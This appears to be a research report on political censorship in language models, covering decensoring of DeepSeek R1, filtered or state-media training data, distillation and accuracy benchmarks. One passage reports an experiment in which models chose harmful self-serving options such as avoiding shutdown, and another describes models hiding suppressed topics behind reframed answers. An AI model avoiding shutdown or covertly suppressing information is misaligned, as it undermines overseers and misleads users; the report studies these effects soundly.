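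The developers' interests are a larger concern, because most of the companies that measure decensored models also made them. The Spanish company Multiverse Computing, for instance, promised "identical behavior on non-censored prompts" in its *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking-Uncensored Release* (2025), and judged its next decensored models on its own censorship test (Multiverse Computing, 2026). By 1 November 2026, anoni.net had found no outside replication of Interpretic's results.

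The evidence on Perplexity's R1 1776 is better because it comes from a competitor. Microsoft was promoting its own version of R1 and would have gained from showing that Perplexity's was censored or broken, but it found R1 1776 almost completely uncensored and close to R1 on most tests. Microsoft's figures for its own model deserve more caution, especially the score for how well answers fit the question, which comes from an internal measure.

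### The alignment tax

Before anyone decensored R1, researchers knew that training a model to behave well could make it worse at other things. In 2022, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on people's ratings of its answers. People preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, but it did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. OpenAI called this loss of ability an "alignment tax" and recovered most of it by mixing some of the pre-training text into the new training.

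Political fine-tuning could cause a similar loss of capability. The InstructGPT results suggest that the size of the loss depends heavily on how the developer trains the model. A company that mixes its political examples with plenty of mathematics, code and ordinary conversation can probably keep the loss small.

MAI-DS-R1 provides a more recent measurement of the tax, from 2025. Many of its 110,000 safety examples taught the model to refuse, so they were similar in form to political training. They helped cut R1's rate of complying with harmful requests by more than half, and its general scores did not fall overall. Microsoft had R1 itself generate the reasoning and answers for the training examples, which probably helped because the examples then resembled the model's normal output. However, the test can't isolate the tax, because Microsoft added the safety and political examples in the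 same project, and a gain from one set could have offset a small loss from the other.

In a 2026 test, the company Hirundo also found little change after removing political behaviour from a Qwen coding model. It reported that the altered model produced working applications about as often as the original on ten programming tasks.

Political training may degrade a model less than the training in InstructGPT did, because political controls concern a small range of subjects, whereas OpenAI was changing how GPT-3 answered nearly every request. The Chinese standard's cap on refusals also gives developers a reason to keep the controls narrow. But political training may instead do more damage, because a model that learns to deny a well-documented event has to contradict something it learned in pre-training. Learning to refuse a request for bomb-making instructions involves no such contradiction,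 so tests of ordinary safety training can't measure the damage done by learning to deny facts.

### Damage that removal would not reveal

R1's steady scores indicate that its ability in mathematics, coding and general knowledge did not depend on the political refusals. Perplexity removed nearly all of those refusals with 40,000 training examples on about 300 topics. Controls closely tied to the rest of the model should have been harder to remove without side effects. Qwen3 models also become more truthful about banned subjects when trained on generic examples of honesty that don't focus on China, which again suggests a fairly narrow control.

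But a decensored model may still lack abilities it would have had if nobody had ever controlled it. Suppose that political fine-tuning had lowered R1's coding score by five points by overwriting something useful. Perplexity's examples were about subjects such as Taiwan and Tiananmen Square, so they wouldn't have restored the lost skill. R1 and R1 1776 would both have scored five points too low, and the comparison would have shown no change. The same is true of anything that DeepSeek left out of the pre-training data. Fine-tuning can supply some missing facts about Chinese politics, but not everything the model might have learned from millions of discarded pages.

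Extra training can also hide a loss. If lifting the controls had raised R1's scores by two points and the retraining had lowered them by two, the scores would again have stayed the same. R1 1776's slightly lower scores fit this explanation as well as the simpler one, that the controls had not lowered the scores and the retraining did slight harm. In MAI-DS-R1, the extra examples may have improved the model by themselves and masked damage that remained.

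To separate these effects, the company could give a third copy of R1 the same amount of new training on subjects unrelated to politics and test it beside the decensored copy. Any difference between the two would come from the political examples rather than from extra training in general. Neither Perplexity's nor Microsoft's model page includes such a test.

Even that would not recover what R1 lost before its release, if it lost anything. To measure any such loss, a developer would have to start with a model that has only been pre-trained and fine-tune two copies identically, except that only one would receive the political examples. DeepSeek could do this with its own data. Outsiders could do something close, because DeepSeek has published the pre-trained model on which it built R1, but they would have to guess what the political examples looked like.

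## What does filtered or censored training data do to a model?

To measure how much the choice of pre-training data harms a model, someone has to train models on different data and compare them. Comparing R1 with its decensored copies can't measure the harm from DeepSeek's choice, because they all learned from the same pre-training text.

Training data can be censored in several ways. A developer can delete political documents. It can collect text from a web that a government has already censored and filled with its own material. It can also train its model on the answers of another model that has political controls, a method called distillation.

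### Deleting text before training

In the technical report for its 2024 model DeepSeek-V2, DeepSeek disclosed that it had filtered contentious content out of the pre-training data, including values shaped by particular regional cultures. The company called this "debiasing" and noticed that the model did slightly worse on tests tied to such cultures. DeepSeek-V2 matched or beat competitors such as Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B on most parts of the MMLU benchmark, but fell behind on the moral-judgement questions, which DeepSeek considered to reflect mainly American values.

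DeepSeek attributed DeepSeek-V2's weak score to the company's filtering. It also asked three people to answer 420 of these questions independently, and they often disagreed with one another and with the official answers. Their disagreement suggests that the questions are partly matters of opinion, but it doesn't explain why DeepSeek-V2 scored lower than Mixtral, since both models were graded against the same answer key.

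Filtering is a plausible explanation for DeepSeek-V2's loss, because the questions test judgements of what is wrong by ordinary American standards. The mix of languages is another, since DeepSeek-V2's training data contained more Chinese than English and probably included less about American life than Mixtral's did, even before filtering. The format is also awkward, because the model must say which of two short stories, if either, describes a clear wrong. A second model trained on the unfiltered data would have settled the matter, but DeepSeek didn't report one, and it didn't list the subjects it had deleted. The disclosure is evidence that a leading Chinese developer removed contentious text and accepted a small loss in American moral judgement, but it didn't report a loss in mathematics or Chinese history.

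Researchers have made the missing comparison using other kinds of text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small English-language models from scratch, varying only the material about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they used a blocklist of terms to remove documents about AI and hostile non-human minds, 9.3 percent of the pre-training data. They replaced them by repeating some of the remaining documents, then fine-tuned both models the same way.

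| Test | Ordinary data | AI text removed |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 53% | 53% |
| Facts about less famous subjects (PopQA) | 11% | 10% |
| School science (ARC Easy) | 85% | 83% |
| Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | 66% | 65% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 35% | 35% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 62% | 61% |
| Letters within words (CUTE) | 33% | 28% |
| Average | 49% | 48% |

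When Tice and colleagues deleted text from the training data, the average score fell by about one point. Half of that drop came from CUTE, a test of spelling and characters with no obvious connection to AI. A single training run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip, so they could not repeat the runs to see how much the scores vary by chance. Adding text seemed to lower the average more than deleting it. The average fell by two to four points when they mixed in invented documents about well-behaved AI systems, which made up about 1 percent of the data.

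An earlier experiment, *Deep Ignorance* by O'Brien and colleagues (2025), removed biology text that could help someone build a weapon. The resulting models knew much less about that subject than models trained on unfiltered data, but did about as well on unrelated tests. But when Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models for *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), they found that removing toxic text made models less likely to produce it and worse on standard benchmarks. Tice and colleagues also point to recent studies in which models were safer when their pre-training data included some toxic text, because they had learned to recognise it.

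These results apply only partly to politics. Tice and colleagues deleted almost a tenth of their data, probably more than a political filter would remove, without harming the model's mathematics. A developer that deletes articles about Chinese dissidents should therefore expect little or no loss in mathematics or coding. Knowledge is harder to protect, because politics runs through history, law, economics and ordinary news, while instructions for making a pathogen are confined to a fairly small technical literature. A crude filter for "Tiananmen" would also delete travel guides to Beijing, and China's rules on data sources can exclude an entire website because of a minority of its pages. A model could lose everything it might have learned about modern Chinese protest movements and still score almost the same on the seven tests in the table.

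Deletion can also change how a model behaves. Tice and colleagues gave their models thousands of scenarios in which an AI could choose a harmful option that served its own ends, such as avoiding shutdown. Before fine-tuning, the model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful option in 45 percent of one set of scenarios, and the model that had seen little about AI chose it in 31 percent. Adding the documents about well-behaved AI had a much larger effect, reducing the figure to 9 percent. Much of that difference remained after fine-tuning. If political text works the same way, a government could influence models more by publishing large amounts of its own material than by deleting what its critics write.

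### Learning from a censored web

Chinese state material is plentiful in the text that developers everywhere use. Mohamed Ahmed and Jeffrey Knockel of the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, searched Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, for 326 websites known to follow Chinese censorship rules. In *The Impact of Online Censorship on LLMs* (2024), they reported finding pages from 325 of them.

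In *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues measured how much training text comes from the state. They gathered about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government and about 199,000 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They then searched for long passages from these articles in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a cleaned-up training dataset derived from Common Crawl. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, contained such passages, roughly 41 times the number that come from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent.

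Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest had spread to other sites, so a developer that blocked every official Chinese site would still collect most of the documents.

Waight and colleagues tested the effect of such text by continuing the pre-training of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta that had been trained on little Chinese text. They trained one copy on scripted news, another on news from state-controlled media that covered similar topics and dates but did not follow a script, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. They then gave all the copies the same English-language fine-tuning. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the first copy's answers to questions in Chinese about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. The other two kinds of text had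 weaker effects.

When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, and so did the copy trained on ordinary web pages. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China is a democratic country.

This experiment is the best evidence that state media can cause slant, because the copies differed only in the added text. But it probably exaggerates the effect on a commercial model. Llama 2 had little other Chinese text to counterbalance the articles. The articles also came at the end of pre-training, and Tice and colleagues found that text added then changes a pre-trained model's behaviour most. Waight and colleagues measured favourability, not accuracy or general capability.

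### Simplified and Traditional Chinese

The training data of commercial models is secret, so researchers have to look for indirect signs of censorship in it. Mainland China uses simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong, where the internet is freer, mostly use traditional ones. The same sentence can be written in either script without changing its grammar or meaning. If a model has absorbed censorship from mainland websites, its answers should be tamer when a question is in simplified characters than when the same question is in traditional ones.

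Ahmed and Knockel saw this pattern in an informal first test. They then ran a much larger one with Rachel Greenstadt of New York University, reported in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025). They asked seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta to "tell me about" 1,147 sensitive subjects, including censored keywords and the names of political prisoners. They also asked about 491 random nouns as a control, and asked every question ten times.

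When asked about the Uyghurs in Simplified Chinese, ChatGPT described the group's language, farming and festivals, and mentioned "some tense relations" with Han people. When asked in Traditional Chinese, it described surveillance, camps and forced indoctrination.

One of their measures was CensorshipDetector, a program they had trained to distinguish articles in Baidu Baike, a mainland online encyclopedia, from articles in Chinese Wikipedia, which China blocks. Although it had not been trained on news stories, it correctly distinguished those in Chinese state media from those in the Chinese edition of the New York Times 91 percent of the time. They also compared refusals, how opinionated the answers were, and how closely the subjects were associated with positive and negative adjectives. They made each comparison once with questions in Chinese and once with questions in English that included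 a request for an answer in one of the two scripts.

Ahmed and colleagues found evidence of censorship bias in every model, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. They counted a significant difference in refusals in either direction, and most of the models refused more often in Traditional Chinese, the opposite of what censorship of the mainland web would predict. With refusals excluded, 20 of the 42 remaining comparisons showed a significant difference on the sensitive subjects, but so did 15 of the 42 on the random nouns. Censorship can hardly explain differences in how models describe ordinary objects, so some of the gap must come from other differences between the two bodies of text, such as regional culture or the amount of writing available.

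The results are clearest for GPT-4o and two versions of Google's Gemini. On Chinese-language questions about sensitive subjects, the detector classified more of their Simplified answers than their Traditional ones as censored. It found no such difference on the random nouns. But for Anthropic's two Claude models, it flagged almost none of the Simplified answers and a substantial share of the Traditional ones.

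Waight and colleagues made a similar comparison between Chinese and English, with a cleaner control. Nine research assistants read pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, without knowing which language each question had been in, and picked the one more favourable to China's government. They chose the answer to the Chinese-language question 75 percent of the time. For questions that were not about China, they chose it about half the time, as expected by chance. Waight and colleagues also tested models on 37 countries that are home to most speakers of their main language. The less free a country's press was, the more models tended to favour its government in the local language compared with English. Both tests gave similar results when repeated on the newest models available in 2026.

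OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta don't have to follow Chinese law, so their models probably picked up this slant by accident. Studies of Chinese models often use American ones as the uncensored standard. If the American models are also slanted when they answer in Chinese, the comparison will understate the slant in the Chinese models. It may also lead researchers to blame a company's deliberate training for answers its model learned from the web.

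### Learning from a censored model

When DeepSeek released R1, it also released six smaller models, made by training versions of Qwen and Llama on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1. In tests by Naseh and colleagues, these models showed little of R1's censorship. On 10,030 English questions selected because R1 censored every one, the smaller models censored between 0.15 and 0.30 percent. The larger of the two Llama versions had the lowest rate.

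The most likely reason is that DeepSeek's training examples contained very little political material. A few of the smaller models' refusals, mostly about Tiananmen Square, closely resembled R1's, so some censored answers may have ended up in the data. Naseh and colleagues counted refusals and stock official replies, so a model could pass their test while getting facts wrong.

They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen on 1,000 reasoning examples, deliberately adding between zero and 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With 30 added, the model censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. With ten, it censored 82 percent, and with ten identically worded plain refusals instead, it censored 98.5 percent.

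In this small-scale experiment, two copies of a model receive the same training except for the political examples, a comparison that the decensored models could not provide.

| Test | No censored examples | 30 censored examples |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| Advanced science (GPQA Diamond) | 41.9% | 43.4% |
| Mathematics (MATH 500) | 84.6% | 81.2% |

Naseh and colleagues concluded that censored training examples had little effect on performance. On MATH 500, however, all six versions trained with censored examples scored about two to five points lower than the version trained without them. If the censored examples caused the drop, more of them should have lowered scores further, but the version with a single censored example scored 81.0 percent, slightly below the version with 30. The uncensored version may have scored higher by chance. On the science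 test, the censored versions did as well or better.

The censored examples did have side effects. The model began to censor other Chinese political subjects that its training had not included. It also skipped its reasoning more often on biology, chemistry and physics questions, apparently copying R1's censored replies. Those answers weren't necessarily wrong, but a model that stops reasoning is likely to make more mistakes on hard problems. The experiment is a limited test of political training because Qwen is a Chinese model and may already have had controls, so even the copy with no added examples was not a neutral starting point.

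### The reports of inherited silence

On 13 August 2026, two news outlets reported that Chinese censorship was turning up in American AI. Osmonbekov's article in Fortune (2026) drew on the Nature study of state media. In *Kinesisk censur läcker in i amerikansk AI*, an article for the Swedish outlet Realtid, Staunstrup (2026) reported that a model trained only on a Chinese model's answers can inherit Beijing's censorship without anyone programming it in, though the censorship did not always carry over fully.

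The research behind the Swedish report found nearly the opposite. CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, had trained a model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash and expected that it might pick up some censorship. Semafor, which broke the story in July, reported that it did not. When CTGT asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, the DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence they existed. The new model replied that evidence shows the Chinese state held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". CTGT used 152 pairs of questions, each matching a question about China with a similar one that didn't mention it, and had AI models from four companies judge the answers.

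CTGT used DeepSeek to teach financial tasks to GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, a Hacker News post by CTGT's founder, cgorlla, reports that the distilled model's behaviour "remained the same as its American base". A bank that trains an American model on DeepSeek's options pricing therefore probably doesn't need to worry that the model will start censoring topics such as Tiananmen Square. But CTGT tested only one pair of models, and training on financial tasks is unlikely to transfer political views.

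CTGT had been looking for subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data unrelated to it. In the original experiments, a "teacher" model with a favourite animal or tree generated sequences of numbers. A "student" trained on those numbers then named the same favourite over 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for a student whose teacher had no favourite, Nature Asia reports. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research, reports that the effect occurs only when teacher and student share the same base model. DeepSeek and GPT-OSS have different base models, so CTGT's result would be expected from this research. The result doesn't rule out subliminal learning when a company distils a large Qwen model into a small one built on the same base.

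A model can learn to deny facts from another model's answers even when the two are unrelated. In a 2026 experiment, Llama-3.2-3B, a small American model that had only been through pre-training, was trained on about 20,000 everyday answers by Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. Before this training, it denied about 1 percent of the documented facts in a set of questions on subjects such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs. Afterwards it denied about 35 percent, even though a filter had already removed every answer it recognised as sensitive to China, which was only four of the 20,000.

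Nobody has yet explained this transfer, but general political content that the filter missed may be responsible. The student model may also matter, because a model fresh from pre-training has no settled way of answering questions and must learn one entirely from its teacher, whereas GPT-OSS had already been through OpenAI's fine-tuning. Adding honest answers worked better than deleting suspicious ones. The share of denied facts fell to about 5 percent after adding one Google model's answers to 660 questions about China.

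The evidence on distillation is mixed. DeepSeek's own smaller models and CTGT's finance model inherited almost none of their teachers' censorship, but the small Llama model inherited many of Qwen's falsehoods. Checking the training data for political subjects is not enough, so anyone who distils a Chinese model needs to test the result on political questions.

### Missing knowledge and suppressed knowledge

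Much of a model's censorship can come from later training rather than from its pre-training data. DeepSeek built both R1 and the general-purpose DeepSeek-V3 on the same pre-trained model. When Naseh and colleagues put their 10,030 questions to DeepSeek-V3, it censored 13 percent. They had chosen the questions because R1 censored them all, which exaggerates the difference, but missing pre-training data can't explain why R1 censored thousands of questions that DeepSeek-V3 didn't. Casademunt and colleagues likewise got more truthful answers from a later version of R1 and two other large Chinese models without teaching them anything new.

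A developer can teach a model to avoid a subject with a few dozen examples, and the Taiwan experiment suggests that this does little harm to its mathematics and science. The main harm is to the model's honesty, and anyone who downloads the model can undo the control with more fine-tuning, as Perplexity and Microsoft did.

Deleting knowledge is harder to do and harder to reverse. The developer has to decide what to remove before pre-training, find every relevant document among billions, and pay for a new training run to undo the decision. The resulting model lacks the information, so its false answers are honest mistakes. Removing one subject can also weaken the model's answers on related ones. A model trained without any material on the 1989 protests will struggle to explain why Zhao Ziyang, then the Communist Party's general secretary, lost his post that year, or why Western governments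 stopped selling China weapons.

A model can't recall a fact it never learned, but a user can supply that fact in the prompt. The models in *Deep Ignorance* could use the biology filtered out of their training data when it appeared in their prompt, so a model that never learned about a historical event might answer correctly after reading a web page about it. A model that has learned to deny the event, however, may keep denying it even after reading the page.

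## How accurate are controlled models on the topics they are controlled on?

If political controls make a model less accurate, the loss should be easiest to find in its answers about politics. Researchers look for it by asking Chinese and non-Chinese models the same questions.

Pan and Xu took their 145 questions about Chinese politics from three sources: events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before it blocked the whole site. They put the questions in Chinese, in most cases 100 times each, to four Chinese models (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five American ones (three versions of GPT and two of Llama 2). DeepSeek and GPT-4o dated from 2025, and the other seven models were from 2023.

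BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36, Ernie Bot 32 and ChatGLM 10. No American model refused more than 2.8 percent of the time. The Chinese models also generally wrote shorter answers, and on average they still did when Pan and Xu left out the refusals.

The results for accuracy are more mixed. Pan and Xu called an answer "completely inaccurate" if it missed the key components of the correct one. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to say that she is a journalist who was arrested. DeepSeek's rate of completely inaccurate answers was about 22 percent, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the GPT models. But BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8 percent, were within the GPT models' range.

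BaiChuan's figure looks good partly because it refused so often. Pan and Xu can't have counted refusals as inaccurate, or BaiChuan's rate would have been at least 60 percent. Let *r* be the share of replies that are refusals and *f* the share that are completely inaccurate. If both are shares of all replies, the chance that an actual answer is completely inaccurate is

*f* / (1 − *r*).

That gives about 21 percent for BaiChuan, 34 percent for DeepSeek and 9 percent for ChatGLM. These figures are rough because Pan and Xu's scoring method agreed with human judgments of accuracy only 83 percent of the time.

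### Censorship or ordinary differences?

Chinese and American models also differ in their training data, intended users and computing power, but these differences are a poor explanation for most of the gap in results. If they explained it, the Chinese models should have done worse on all kinds of questions. Thirty of the 145 questions were about less sensitive subjects that people in China can look up on Baidu's search engine, such as regulations, historical events and top leaders. On these, the gap in refusals was much smaller and the answers were of similar length.

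Censored training data is harder to rule out this way. Censors remove writing about protests and dissidents but leave writing about regulations alone, so a model that was merely trained on censored web text would also do worst on the sensitive questions.

Pan and Xu also asked the questions in English, except to Ernie Bot. If gaps in Chinese-language text were the main cause of the refusals, a Chinese model should have refused far less in English. The models did refuse less in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The test is imperfect because what a model learns in one language can affect its answers in another, and a company can filter its English data too.

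Pan and Xu used a version of ChatGLM released before China's rules took effect, and it refused much less than the three later Chinese models. The rules may explain the difference, but this is only one model, and Pan and Xu point out that its academic origins may also explain it.

Pan and Xu's study is observational. They compared existing models and could not choose which companies the rules applied to, and they say the study does not establish that regulation caused the refusals. The evidence still favours deliberate control over other explanations for the refusals. The evidence for deliberate control is weaker for the inaccurate answers, because a model that knows little and guesses can also produce them.

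They also reached the models through programming interfaces, and results can depend on whose interface is used. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions through Moonshot's own interface but answered them through another company's. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek-R1's answers on sensitive Chinese subjects differed sharply from those of other models, but the answers of a copy hosted by Amazon did not. Hosting can't be the whole explanation, because Naseh and colleagues found heavy censorship in a copy they ran themselves.

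### The range of models in late 2026

Most of the models Pan and Xu tested are now obsolete. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, a study for the testing company Vals AI, Ozerov (2026) asked more than two dozen recent models hundreds of sensitive questions about China. When asked whether China violates human rights, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and pointed to extensive documentation by the United Nations, journalists and researchers.

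Ozerov scored each answer for "pro-China lean" on a scale from −1 to +1. Two Chinese models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3.8 Max, leaned furthest towards the Chinese government. But the South Korean model Solar Pro 4 leaned further than several Chinese models, and China's MiMo V2.6 Pro leaned slightly less than Google's Gemini 4 Argon. DeepSeek's latest model still refused many political questions. Other recent Chinese models rarely refused, and often endorsed official positions instead.

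The German company Aleph Alpha published a harsher assessment in September. It asked six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot 967 hand-picked questions on subjects such as Tiananmen Square, Taiwan, Xinjiang and internet censorship, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), an article on a Czech technology site. An automated judge classified each reply as a balanced explanation, a repetition of the Chinese Communist Party's position, an evasion or a refusal. Only 17 to 41 percent of replies were balanced, depending on the model, compared with 70 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 92 percent for Mistral Small.

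DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of the questions, so it could not have scored much above 33 percent even if all its other answers had been balanced. A model that answered every question but repeated the party line in two thirds of its answers would get the same score. Claude's score of 70 percent also suggests that the test measures more than Chinese censorship. Jarvis AI notes that Aleph Alpha sells "sovereign" AI to governments and businesses and benefits from making Chinese rivals look bad.

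The Chinese models mostly gave balanced answers to Aleph Alpha's general questions unrelated to China. When asked about censorship in the United States, however, Qwen 3.6 began with a fairly balanced description but ended by defending China's management of the internet. The Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS) found such shifts more often when it asked about human rights, opposition and ethnic minorities in other countries. In its *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, Kimi switched to official Chinese messaging in about one in three answers on politically sensitive topics, and DeepSeek in about one in four. Some answers left out the country in the question altogether. A user asking about opposition parties in another country could therefore get a poor answer because of a control meant for questions about China.

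Models from countries without such laws can fail badly too. In *Europe, we have a problem*, Mendès France (2026) asked Mistral Medium, a French model, about camps in Xinjiang. In 69 of 70 answers in Chinese, the model denied that the camps exist. It never denied their existence in French or English, though Mendès France asked far fewer times in those languages. In Chinese, Mistral Large 4 refused to write a tribute for the anniversary of the Tiananmen massacre, sometimes citing Chinese law. These failures most likely come from training data rather than a control that Mistral chose to install.

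Researchers disagree about how much language matters for Chinese models. Ozerov found them more favourable to the government in Chinese than in English, and the gap was wider than for American models. But in *Controlling information in the age of AI*, a test of three Chinese chatbots on about 30 topics, questions in English, French and Japanese got almost the same results as those in Mandarin. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a benchmark on Taiwan's sovereignty, gives DeepSeek Chat and Kimi K2.5 one point out of ten in both Chinese and English. If a model fails almost every question in English, a test can't show it doing much worse in Chinese, which may explain part of the disagreement.

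The setting also changes the answers. Some models, including American ones, became more favourable to China when Ozerov's system prompt placed them at a company in mainland China rather than the United States. Chinese models typically refused less and leaned less towards the government when Ozerov ran them inside coding-agent software. No single percentage describes a model's accuracy on Chinese politics in every use.

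### From refusal to reframing

A model can appear to answer a question while avoiding its subject. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 by comparing its written-out reasoning with its final answers. They collected 646 topics from China Digital Times, an archive of material censored in China, and asked R1 in Chinese to comment on each. They also included 20 topics unrelated to China, such as the Suez Canal blockage and the death of Queen Elizabeth II.

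R1 returned an error message or an empty reply for only 12 of the 646 sensitive topics. For another 72, or 11 percent, its reasoning contained words from the topic but its final answer contained none. These 72 topics mostly involved criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action. Neither result occurred with the comparison topics. Counting only error messages and empty replies would have put R1's censorship rate at 2 percent.

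Counting words is a crude way to find evasion. It would flag an answer that discusses a protest in different words, and miss one that repeats the topic's name and then praises the government. But when R1's reasoning is on topic and its answer is not, this at least shows that R1 had identified the subject, which is relevant to whether such a model has the information it leaves out.

Qiu and colleagues also tried to find out what R1 had removed from its answers. They gave its reasoning to DeepSeek-V3 and treated V3's answer as the one R1 should have written. Words such as "government", "transparency" and "oversight" appeared less often in R1's actual answers, while "innovation" and "enhance", both common in the party newspaper People's Daily, appeared more often. This part is less convincing because R1 also used words like "dimension" and "core" less often, which may reflect the two models'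 writing habits, and because V3 has political controls of its own.

Reasoning text can also contain what look like instructions. The think tank CEPA describes reasoning in which Qwen wrote that its answers on China should be "positive and constructive, avoid criticism, and emphasize achievements". This fits a policy of reframing, but a model can write such a sentence even if its developer never supplied those words.

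The best evidence of a change over time comes from models that can interpret images. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven Chinese models and two from elsewhere, mostly on photographs of politically sensitive subjects. They recorded refusals separately from reframing, which they call "state-aligned framing". One answer described the tanks on Chang'an Avenue in 1989 as a military parade, and another called a detention facility a vocational training centre.

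Four of the models were successive generations of Qwen.

| Model | Release | Refusals | State-aligned framing | Typical answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | August 2024 | 9.0% | 4.8% | 203 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | January 2025 | 5.4% | 7.2% | 328 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | September 2025 | 2.0% | 21.4% | 893 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | November 2025 | 4.6% | 33.0% | 806 |

Reframing rose almost sevenfold while refusals fell by about half. Qwen would seem to have become more open if judged by refusals alone.

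Alibaba may have trained the newer models to reframe, which would fit the Chinese standard's limit on refusals. But the newer models also wrote answers about four times as long, which left more room for official phrases. They may recognise more of the people and events in the photographs, and a model that identifies only "a man in front of tanks" cannot reframe the event. The models also differ in size, and the latest has a new architecture. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these technical changes from policy changes, and that four generations are too few to establish a trend statistically.

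Their comparison of more and less sensitive images is better evidence that the reframing is political. On the sensitive images, Chinese models reframed 18.4 percent of the time and the others 5.9 percent. On the less sensitive ones, such as the standard portrait of Mao, the figures were 3.5 and 0.4 percent. Subtracting one gap from the other gives

(18.4 − 5.9) − (3.5 − 0.4) = 9.4 percentage points,

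or 9.3 before rounding. A general difference between Chinese and other models should have widened both gaps equally. Like Pan and Xu's set of less sensitive questions, however, this method can't distinguish deliberate training from censored data.

Showing a model a photograph may hide the problem. When Yang and colleagues named a subject in writing without an image, the nine models together reframed 36.5 percent of the time and refused 25 percent of the time. When the researchers showed the models images of the same subjects, reframing fell to 9.8 percent.

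### Avoiding politics or avoiding falsehoods?

A model may refuse to write a political post because it avoids the subject or because the post would spread a false claim. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between these two reasons. It asked 17 current models to write social media posts promoting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed outlets, and its scores excluded any claims that a fact-check had confirmed as true. On this test alone, Kimi K3 looked responsible because it complied with only a quarter of the requests.

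They then asked for posts on 50 harmless facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics, and on 50 well-documented claims critical of China, such as the mass detention of Uyghurs. The table shows how often some of the models wrote a post that kept the claim intact.

| Model | State-backed claims | Harmless facts | Documented claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67% | 96% | 18% |
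| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62% | 96% | 41% |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 88% | 24% |
| GLM 5.2 | 76% | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 95% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63% | 98% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13% | 70% | 83% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash was more than three times as likely to promote a state-backed claim as a documented claim critical of China. Caution about falsehood can't explain that difference. DeepSeek's willingness to promote facts was 78 points lower for critical facts than for harmless ones, compared with 18 points lower for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of DeepSeek's drop may therefore be ordinary caution about contentious subjects, but most of it is probably political avoidance.

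Kimi K3 seems to combine the two. In 74 percent of its responses, it flagged a state-backed claim as false or questionable, which shows real caution. But it was no more likely to write about documented abuses in China than about those state-backed claims. Moonshot's filter blocked 55 of the 200 requests about China before the model could answer, and the rest of the shortfall must come from the model itself.

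GLM 5.2 is an exception among the Chinese models. It treated claims critical of China almost like any other facts, but it also spread state-backed claims most readily of the four, which suggests that weak political controls don't ensure accuracy.

InfoOps Bench measures what a model will write on request, in English only. A model that refuses to write a post about Uyghur detention might still answer a direct question about it correctly. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) describes a similar design for refusals. It pairs harmful political requests with equally severe requests on other subjects, so that a model's general strictness cancels out.

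### Who decides what is accurate?

Accuracy is easy to judge for many questions. For example, the Chinese authorities arrested the journalist Gao Yu, and a grader can check whether an answer includes that fact. "Is China a democracy?" is harder to grade because the answer depends partly on what "democracy" means. A benchmark that mixes the two kinds of question can't distinguish factual errors from political disagreement.

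"Balanced" is a particularly awkward standard for accuracy, because an answer that gives equal space to the evidence for Uyghur detention camps and to official denials may look balanced but mislead the reader. Ozerov's "pro-China lean" doesn't measure accuracy either. It includes answers that describe the Chinese government positively from a Western liberal-democratic point of view, so a true statement about falling poverty in China could raise a model's score.

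*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* avoids choosing a standard by measuring how far a model's answers depart from those of a comparison group of models. The group was mostly Western, and the paper acknowledges that a different group could produce different results. A model that departs from the group may also be right. Lim and Röttger (2026) reduce the imbalance by having models write about 60 political issues drawn from both the United States and China, so that models from each country write about their own country's politics.

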